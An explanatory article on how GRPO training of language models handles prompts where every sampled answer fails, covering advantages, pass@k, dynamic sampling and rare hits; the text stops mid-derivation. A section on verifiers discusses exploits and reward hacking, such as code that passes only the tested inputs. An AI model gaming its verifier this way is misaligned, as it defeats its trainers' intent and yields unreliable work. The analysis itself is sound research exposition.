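# Prompts where every rollout fails in GRPO, and where new successes can come from

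## How GRPO learns from groups of sampled answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For each prompt, it samples several complete answers from the model, scores them, and compares each score with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the model so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse-than-average answers less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the AI company DeepSeek, introduced the method, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still uses nearly the same objective.

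The reward signal from a prompt comes from differences in reward between its sampled answers, so there is no signal when every answer fails. Models still sometimes begin to succeed on such prompts later in training. Practice on other prompts may have taught the model something that carries over, or the model may now produce answers that fool the checking program. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what the update responds to.

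### Rewards from a checking program

A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities assigned to the answer's tokens. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi$ for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the model for a prompt during training.

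Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly used scores from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a checking function, called the *verifier*. In the simplest case, the verifier returns 1 if the rollout passes and 0 if it fails.

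Mroueh (2025) distinguishes three kinds of check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A program can match the final answer against a known correct one, as in mathematics problems; run the model's code against a set of tests; or check that the output meets a constraint, such as a required format.

In each training step, the training program draws some prompts, samples rollouts for each, has the verifier grade them, and changes $\theta$ slightly to make rollouts with high rewards more likely. Training uses no worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of GRPO. To train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the DeepSeek team used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps. The model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

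### The policy gradient

The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, averaged over prompts and over the rollouts that the model samples for them. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, write its gradient in the standard form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout $y$ more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction. So the method samples rollouts, grades them, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward.

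With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule reinforces successes and does nothing with failures. It works on average but is noisy, because each step uses a small random sample. The usual remedy is to replace the reward with $r(x,y) - b(x)$, where the baseline $b(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the particular rollout. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities over all possible answers sum to 1 for any $\theta$, so the baseline's expected contribution is $b(x)$ times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the *advantage*. A failure now has a negative advantage, so the update lowers its probability.

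A good baseline is the expected reward on that prompt, which for 0/1 rewards is the model's chance of passing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO is based on, trains a separate network to predict this expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this network is typically about as large as the language model and is hard to train well when only the last token receives a score. GRPO removes the network and estimates the baseline from other answers to the same prompt.

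### The group-relative advantage

For each prompt GRPO samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In a group of 8 where one rollout passes and seven fail, the mean reward is $1/8 = 0.125$. The variance is $0.125 \times 0.875 \approx 0.109$, so the standard deviation is 0.331. The passing rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failing one gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The eight advantages sum to zero because each is a reward's difference from the group mean, divided by the same standard deviation.

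Mroueh gives the general rule for 0/1 rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts pass, a success has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For groups of 8 that comes to:

| Passing rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
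| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success on a hard prompt thus affects the parameter update much more than one success among many. Part of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this step because the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts agree. Under that variant, the lone success gets +0.875 and a success in an evenly split group gets +0.5, a much smaller gap. The drawback, the textbook notes, is that prompts with only a few correct answers, where a success may be most valuable, get less weight.

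When the verifier grades only the final result, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update reinforces a false start in a successful answer along with the step that corrected it.

### The clipped ratio and the KL penalty

The full objective adds two safeguards. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the version of the model that produced the rollouts, and $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$ for the change in a rollout's probability since then, it reads:

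$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

(Most implementations compute the ratio token by token, which changes nothing in what follows.)

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a training program often takes several small update steps on the same rollouts. At the first step, the model has not changed yet, so $\rho_i = 1$ and the gradient of $\rho_i A_i$ is $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the earlier policy gradient with the group-relative advantage. At later steps, the ratio moves away from 1, and the clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a successful rollout is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it, its term in the objective becomes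 constant and it stops contributing to the gradient. A failed rollout stops contributing once its probability drops below 0.8 times its old value.

How much the clip matters varies widely between runs. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the model's first reinforcement learning stage, which puts the upper limit at 11 and removes the lower one, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The paper explains that a low value cuts off the gradient for a significant number of tokens and degrades the model's performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

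The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the current model with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began, and penalizes the current model for moving away from it. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the team also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many later reasoning runs omit the penalty. The penalty does not depend on the rewards, so the verifier affects a GRPO update only through the advantages.

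### Success rates and pass@k

A prompt's *success rate* $p$ is the probability that one rollout on it passes the verifier. Nobody can read $p$ off the parameters, so one has to sample and count. For hard problems the more useful number is often *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers passes. If the samples are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

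$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 256$, the chance that every sample fails is $0.99^{256} \approx 0.08$, so pass@256 is about 0.92. For the same problem, pass@8 is only about 0.08, so a group of 8 will usually contain no success, even though 256 samples would very probably include at least one.

Researchers estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples, and the obvious way of doing it is slightly wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented OpenAI's Codex model, drew $n \geq k$ samples per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and used

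$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of $k$-sized subsets of the $n$ samples that contain no success. Averaged over repeated experiments, the estimator gives exactly $1-(1-p)^k$. Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in that formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. With one success in 200 samples, for instance, the estimator gives a pass@100 of 0.5, while the substitution gives 0.39.

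Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, which can hide large differences between them. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Success rates differed enormously between problems. If every problem had a rate of 0.288, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues show three example problems with rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. They also found that the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, affects the scores. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A success rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a comparison between two models has to hold those settings fixed.

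The most important comparison in RLVR is with the *base model*, the model before the reinforcement learning run. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended pass@k from code to mathematics and visual reasoning to measure how many problems a model can solve at all. Researchers disagree about whether training increases that number. A *base-unsolved problem* is one where none of a stated number of base-model samples passes. The pass@k estimator then returns 0 for every $k$, but the true success probability $p$ may well be positive. At $p = 0.001$, 256 straight failures happen about 77% of the time.

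Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that with 8 rollouts per problem, the observed success rate can only change in steps of one eighth. If all 8 rollouts fail, the problem could be impossible, one the model solves fairly often, or anything in between.

### What the verifier rewards and what the designer wants

So far, "success" has meant passing the verifier. The designer of a training run usually wants something else, such as sound mathematical reasoning or a program that works on all inputs, but the equations represent that goal only through the reward $r$.

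An *exploit* is a rollout that passes the verifier without doing the intended task. For example, a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a reward of 1 to a correct derivation and also to a wrong one that happens to end on the right number. The Codex test problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a program that handles only the tested inputs would pass them all. If the one passing rollout in the worked group above is an exploit, its advantage is still +2.65, and the update makes it more likely, just as it would a real solution.

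How often lucky guesses pass depends on the verifier and the problems. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer rested on correct reasoning. On the harder AIME problems, the count was 5 out of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. So the base model could solve most of these problems with correct reasoning. But because a problem counts if it has even one valid solution, the share of lucky guesses among all passing answers could be considerably higher than these counts suggest.

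Verifiers are considered less prone than learned reward models to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. The DeepSeek team kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to this problem. Mroueh also considers verifiable rewards more resistant, but adds that the Tulu 3 team saw reward hacking with verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

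GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a prompt that the model always fails, because it needs at least one passing rollout, whether or not that rollout passed honestly. In the worked group, one success in eight was enough to give all eight rollouts nonzero advantages.

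## Why a prompt whose rollouts all fail gives no gradient

If the one passing rollout in the worked group had failed, all eight rewards would be 0. GRPO relies on differences between rewards within a group, so the prompt would add nothing to the reward part of the update. A group in which every rollout gets reward 0 is an *all-fail group*.

Models learn little from very hard prompts for two reasons, which explanations often mix up. First, a small group of rollouts usually contains no success, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Second, the gradient that the samples estimate is itself very small when success is rare, and sampling more rollouts does not make it bigger.

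### The derivation

Suppose the verifier fails all $G$ rollouts, so that $r_1 = \dots = r_G = 0$. The group mean is then

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i = 0$$

and each rollout's difference from the mean is $r_i - \bar r = 0 - 0 = 0$. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so the advantage formula as it stands would give 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant $\delta$ to the denominator, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) do when they go through these steps in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*:

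$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta} = \frac{0}{0 + \delta} = 0$$

Each rollout contributes its advantage times the direction that makes it more likely. With every advantage at zero, the sum is zero too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

Clipping the ratio doesn't change this, because each term in the objective is the smaller of two products that both contain the factor $A_i = 0$. The term stays at zero however much the model changes, so further update steps on the same rollouts get no gradient from it either.

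The constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.0001 for GRPO training. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, this lowers the success's advantage from 2.646 to 2.645.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help, because the advantage is then $r_i - \bar r$, which is already 0. More generally, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Groups Split* that if the advantage is the difference from the group mean times any finite number, every advantage in a group with equal rewards is 0.

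When all eight rollouts in a group fail, none did worse than the group average, so this prompt's rewards don't lead GRPO to make any of the wrong answers less likely. One answer may be a single sign error away from a correct solution and another far from it, but with a reward of 0 or 1, both get 0. In PPO, if the baseline network predicts a success rate of 0.05, each failure gets an advantage of −0.05 before any normalization. This makes the sampled wrong answers slightly less likely, but it doesn't show the model which answer is right.

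The same algebra applies when every rollout passes. The mean reward is 1, every difference from it is 0, and the prompt contributes no gradient. But the model already solves such a prompt, so it has nothing left to learn from it.

### How often a group fails entirely

For a prompt with success rate $p$, the chance of an all-fail group is 1 minus pass@G, or $(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
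|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

Groups of 64 nearly eliminate the problem at a success rate of 0.1 but barely reduce it at 0.001. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups have uniform rewards once the success rate drops below 0.083 for groups of 8, 0.042 for groups of 16, and 0.011 for groups of 64.

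The last column can also represent a whole training run. Ellison and colleagues made 8 passes over their problems with 8 rollouts each time, or about 64 rollouts per problem. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.001 throughout such a run would have a 94% chance of never earning a reward.

Learning on a hard prompt comes in bursts, which averages over groups don't show. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a prompt with $p = 0.05$ and groups of 8. The expected spread of rewards within a group is well above zero, yet about 66% of groups have no spread. Most visits to the prompt therefore give no gradient, while a lone success in a group gets an advantage of +2.65.

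A success rate of exactly 0 is rarer than it might appear from the table, because a language model assigns every token some probability, so any correct answer that fits within the length limit has at least a tiny chance of appearing. Sampling settings can reduce that chance to zero. The GRPO trainer that Latif and colleagues used sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. With that setting, a prompt has a success rate of exactly 0 if every correct answer needs a token outside that set.

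### How small the true gradient is

Now suppose that sampling were free, and that the training program could compute the gradient of $p$ exactly. The success rate is the total probability of all the correct answers, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second step uses the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value. The last sum weights each correct answer by its probability. Those weights add up to $p$, so dividing by $p$ turns the sum into an average over correct answers:

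$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the *score* of $y$, which is unrelated to a grade. The gradient of the success rate $p$ is $p$ times the mean score of the correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this identity in the equivalent form $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta\, p / p$, where both sides equal this mean score.

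A model with one parameter $z$ and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, shows the effect. Let the right answer have probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its score, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$, is $1-p$, so the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is near zero, a small increase in $z$ therefore barely changes $p$. The gradient is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, and about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. These values involve no sampling error.

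Larger groups do not change this. If GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation and averages over the group, its expected update is $(1 - 1/G)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$. The factor is slightly below 1 because each rollout's reward is part of its own baseline. It is 0.875 for $G = 8$ and 0.984 for $G = 64$, so eight times as many rollouts make the average update only 12.5% larger. At $p = 0.01$, a group of 64 contains a success 47% of the time, against 8% for a group of 8, but one success among 64 counts for much less in the group average, so the larger group produces more frequent but smaller updates.

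Dividing by the standard deviation makes the decline less steep. In very large groups the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and GRPO's expected update approaches $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the mean score of the correct answers. That factor is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.001$, so it falls by a factor of about 32 while $p$ falls by a factor of 500. In effect, GRPO then optimizes a different objective from the plain success rate, one that gives more weight to rare successes.

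*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes training on $\log p$ instead of $p$, which removes the factor of $p$ entirely. This multiplies the gradient by $1/p$, which, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, gives more weight to inputs where success is rare. With a finite number of rollouts, however, a small factor returns because the estimate from $N$ rollouts is zero whenever none of them passes. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of $\log p$ times pass@N. At $p = 0.001$ with 8 rollouts, pass@8 is 0.8%, so the average update is less than a hundredth of the full gradient of $\log p$.

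A method that makes no update from all-fail groups can learn from at most a share $Gp$ of its groups. The advantages within any one group are bounded, so for a fixed group size the average update shrinks towards zero as $p$ does, however the method weights successes. Some objectives produce a gradient even less often. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) finds that a method that rewards pass@k directly produces one only when exactly one of the $k$ sampled answers succeeds.

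Training is therefore slow when the starting success rate is low. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model with two possible responses. They prove that as the starting success rate falls, the expected time for plain GRPO to reach a fixed higher rate grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the starting rate. By that scaling, a problem that starts at 0.001 takes on the order of ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01. The model has only one prompt, so it leaves out any help from training on other prompts.

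### What can still move the model on such a prompt

Only the part of the update that depends on the rewards is zero. Other terms in the training objective can still produce a gradient from the same rollouts.

The most common additional loss term is the KL penalty. For a group with identical rewards, Latif and colleagues write, "only the KL term acts on it". By moving the model back towards the reference model, the penalty might restore a success rate that earlier training had lowered, but it contains no information about which answers are correct. At the start of a run, when the model and the reference are the same, its gradient is also zero. Some runs also add an entropy bonus, a term that favours more random token choices. It spreads probability over more answers, which may raise or lower the success rate.

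Format and length rewards work differently, because they change the rewards themselves. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four of them use the required format and get a reward of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the four well-formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A group with four correct answers would get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a reward of 0.1 for formatting and a reward of 1 for solving the problem. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so its advantages would be ±0.05. Similarly, if a length penalty is applied to eight wrong answers, the shorter ones get positive advantages, and the model learns to write shorter wrong answers.

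The reward matters when interpreting experiments, because a group with no correct answer gives no gradient only if the reward depends on correctness alone. Ellison and colleagues used no format or length rewards, to keep the rewards strictly binary. Aphale and Liu also left out format rewards, because these could mask the signal about ability.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, can change the parameters even when a whole batch gives no gradient. Common optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, so the parameters continue to move for a while. Weight decay also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Aphale and Liu suggest that both effects reduce a model's ability once most of its groups have uniform rewards, though they do not test either one separately.

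Every other prompt in the batch updates the same parameters, so a model's behaviour on a prompt can change a great deal even when that prompt contributes no gradient.

### Dynamic sampling

Empty groups waste compute, and they can also shrink the gradient from the rest of the batch. The loss that Latif and colleagues used, for example, averages over all tokens in the batch, including tokens from rollouts with zero advantage, so the average gradient gets smaller as the number of empty groups grows.

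The standard remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in DAPO (2025), an open reinforcement learning system for language models. The training program samples a group, discards it if all its rewards are the same, and samples again to replace it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) uses the technique and describes it as a filter that keeps only the prompts whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation for each update.

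Some versions fill the gap with a different prompt, and others try the same one again. Ellison and colleagues allowed up to four extra groups of 8 for the same prompt before dropping it for that step. This helps modestly on hard prompts. At $p = 0.01$, the chance of finding no success falls from 92% with one group to 67% with five. At $p = 0.001$, it is still 96% with five groups.

In their runs, dynamic sampling generated 1.48 times as many groups per update as plain GRPO. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 38.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and from 48.1% to 48.7% for the 4B version. The smaller model's gain comes mostly from one of the three training runs, in which plain GRPO did unusually badly. The filter makes the batch more informative, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Train Less, Learn More* that the discarded rollouts have already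 used compute. If a share $f$ of prompts yields no correct answer, keeping the batch full takes $1/(1-f)$ times as many prompts.

The filter discards an all-fail group before it reaches the optimizer, so its rollouts contribute no KL penalty or entropy bonus either, and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. Methods that use all-fail groups instead of discarding them have to change the reward, the advantage or the sampling to get a signal.

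### How common all-fail groups are

In ordinary GRPO runs, about half of all groups have uniform rewards. Ellison and colleagues trained 1.7B and 4B models on 17,398 mathematics problems and, separately, on 6,400 logic puzzles, with groups of 8. On mathematics, 45.8% of groups had mixed rewards for the 1.7B model and 53.4% for the 4B model. On the logic puzzles, the shares were 37.2% and 42.8%. The remaining 47% to 63% of groups, which include both all-fail and all-pass groups, contributed no reward gradient.

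Counting only all-fail groups, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 35% of prompts had no correct rollout in their training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By their formula, keeping a full batch when 35% of prompts fail takes about 1.5 times as many prompts. The models could solve some of these prompts with more attempts. When all-fail prompts were given a few extra rollouts at a time, stopping at the first success, the proportion of prompts with at least one correct answer rose by 26%.

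Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a higher share of all-fail prompts goes with worse results. They compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training). For each variant at each checkpoint, they recorded the share of all-fail prompts and a relative score, which is the variant's test score divided by the better of the two variants' scores at that step. They report a correlation of −0.86 between the two, so checkpoints with more all-fail prompts tended to have lower relative scores.

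That correlation is strong, but it is weak evidence of causation. Weaker models fail more prompts, so the same pattern would appear even if empty groups did no harm. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. In addition, the scores are scaled so that the better variant at each step always gets exactly 1. The derivation gives a better reason than the correlation to think that all-fail groups slow training.

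The share of groups in which every rollout fails can also grow during a run. Aphale and Liu followed a 3-billion-parameter coding model that had gone through 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) before GRPO. In one run, its average success rate on 40 test problems fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. If every prompt had the average success rate, the share of all-fail groups of 8 would have risen from 49% to 85%. Because real prompts vary in difficulty, the share would be higher at the same average rate. Aphale and Liu describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which fewer successes mean less signal, and less signal means the model cannot recover. Other versions of the model, with less fine-tuning before GRPO, did not collapse in this way.

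The most useful figure for understanding where new successes come from is the share of problems that never earn a reward during a training run. Chen, He and Zhao measured this share for hard examples, which they define as those with an initial success rate below 10%. They used groups of 8 rollouts and dynamic sampling.

| Model | Training problems | Hard examples with no reward in training |
|---|---|---|
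| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, difficulty levels 1–4 | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, difficulty levels 3–5 | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR, about 40,000 problems | 47.2% |

Both the model and the problems change from row to row, so the rise down the table cannot be put down to either one. The figures also run high. Chen, He and Zhao trained each model three times and counted an example if it went without reward in any of the three runs, so the share in a typical single run is probably lower. (Many of the hard examples that did earn rewards still failed to improve, which is a separate puzzle.)

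As with base-unsolved problems, a run without reward does not show that the success rate was zero.

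## The argument that new successes must come from somewhere else

Suppose a model fails a problem every time before training and passes it by the end of a GRPO run. The missing gradient seems to show that the reward on that problem played no part in the first success:

1. An all-fail group gives no reward gradient.
2. A problem that the base model never solves produces only all-fail groups.
3. So the reward on that problem cannot produce the first success on it.
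4. The first success must therefore have another origin, such as training on other problems, outside help, or a flaw in the verifier.

Premise 1 holds for 0/1 rewards. Step 3 is also true, but it applies to every problem, including easy ones. A verifier can only reward a rollout that the model has already produced, so reward on a problem never causes the first success on it. On an easy problem, the first success comes from sampling a model that could already solve it, so no other source is needed. Premise 2 is meant to rule out this explanation for hard problems, but it often fails to.

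### Rare hits

In practice, "never solves" means that none of $n$ samples passed, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound on the success rate is 1.2% after 256 failures in a row and 0.037% after 8,192. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to study which problems models become able or unable to solve through training. Its results on a set of dice puzzles show how much the number of samples matters. The base model solved 36% of the puzzles with 256 attempts at each, and all of them with 8,192.

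Training then gives the model more attempts. In their work on overtraining, Chen and colleagues drew 8 rollouts per problem in each of about 20 passes through the data, or about 160 rollouts per problem. If a problem has $p = 0.005$, the chance that 256 base-model samples all fail is $0.995^{256} \approx 0.28$. The chance that at least one of 160 training rollouts passes is $1 - 0.995^{160} \approx 0.55$, even if training never changes $p$. A *rare hit* is a passing rollout sampled by chance on a problem with a very low but nonzero success rate.

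| Success rate $p$ | All 256 base samples fail | At least one of 160 training rollouts passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.005 | 27.7% | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 0.001 | 77.4% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.0001 | 97.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last column peaks at 18%, for a success rate of about 0.003. So if success rates stay constant, on average at most 18% of all problems can fail all 256 base samples and then pass at least once in 160 training rollouts, whatever the mix of difficulties. With 8,192 base samples, the maximum is 0.7%. Rare hits could therefore explain many new successes after a base check of ordinary size, but very few after a thorough one. If 5% of the problems in a large set failed 8,192 times and then passed during training, something must have raised their success rates.

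Once a rare success occurs, GRPO reinforces it like any other, and the model can then keep learning from the problem's own reward. Learning may still stall, because at a success rate of $p = 0.005$ the next success is on average 200 rollouts away, or 25 groups of 8, unless the first update raises the rate noticeably.

An all-fail group is weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model. Chen and colleagues calculate that a group of 8 fails entirely 97.9% of the time when a problem's pass@256 is 0.5. Even at a pass@256 of 0.999, where 256 attempts almost always include a success, all 8 fail 80.6% of the time.

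A problem can also move from "unsolved" to "solved" between two evaluations without any change in its success rate. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts that go from no passing rollouts to at least one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and used 64 rollouts per prompt to determine which were solved. They then continued training twice from one checkpoint, changing only the sampling randomness. In the first continuation, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the second, the averages were 118 and 103.

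If success rates had not changed between two rounds of sampling, about as many prompts would go from no passes to some as from some to none. A prompt that passes about once in 64 attempts is as likely to pass only in the first round as only in the second. The near balance suggests that much of the movement was sampling noise, though real gains and losses of similar size would look the same. The jumps from zero can also look more abrupt than the change in the underlying success rate, because the rate can rise smoothly while the number of passes rises only in whole numbers.

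Chen and colleagues offer a way to judge whether the success rate on a single problem has changed. Suppose the base model fails all 256 samples and a later checkpoint passes some of its 256. If the success rate stayed the same, each pass was equally likely to fall in either set, so a single pass lands in the later set half the time, and five passes all land there about 3% of the time. They followed 265 benchmark problems that the base model had failed 256 times. After two epochs of training, 70 had at least one passing sample, but 43 of these had exactly one and only 3 had five or more. Because they tested hundreds of problems, chance could account for some of those 3 too.

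Over six checkpoints, 68 of the 265 problems had a passing sample at two or more checkpoints in a row. A single lucky sample cannot explain this, but a low, constant success rate could explain some of these cases. The problems were not in the training set, so no reward reinforced a passing sample on them, and any real rise in their success rates had to come from training on other problems.

### A model with separate parameters for every prompt

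To see what such training adds, suppose a policy has separate parameters for each prompt, like a table with one row of answer probabilities per prompt. Its training uses GRPO with 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty, entropy bonus or weight decay.

In this model, an all-fail group leaves its prompt's row unchanged, and updates from other prompts change only their own rows. Optimizer momentum cannot move the row either, because a row that has never had a gradient has no past gradients to average. Without outside help, the success rate therefore stays at its starting value $p$ until a rollout passes. The chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts passes is exactly $1-(1-p)^N$. For a problem with a success rate of one in a million, the chance in 160 rollouts is about 1 in 6,250.

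In a real language model, all prompts share the same parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) follows earlier work in splitting the change in an answer's log-probability into a term from its own prompt and terms from all the other prompts. If prompts share no parameters, the terms from other prompts are exactly zero.

Li and colleagues also tested this on a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters, which answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. They set the verifier to accept one particular wrong answer for each problem, and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from 1 to all 64. In the ordinary model, shared by all the problems, the wrong answers' share of the accepted probability after training rose by about 2.1 percentage points with each doubling of that number. When they instead gave every problem its own copy of the network,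 starting from the same checkpoint, the increase was 0.2 points per doubling, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So the answers the verifier accepted on other problems affected the outcome only when the problems shared parameters. The experiment used exact gradients over all 100 possible answers, so it had no empty groups. Because the network was so small, the results don't show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

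### How updates on other prompts change a success rate

Take a prompt $x$ whose group fails entirely. The rest of the batch changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = \eta\, g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the update direction. For a small step, the change in $\log p$ is approximately the inner product of the parameter change with the gradient of $\log p$. That gradient is the mean score of the correct answers, the identity from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that appeared in the previous section. This gives

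$$\Delta \log p(x) \approx \eta\, \langle g, \bar s(x) \rangle, \qquad \bar s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

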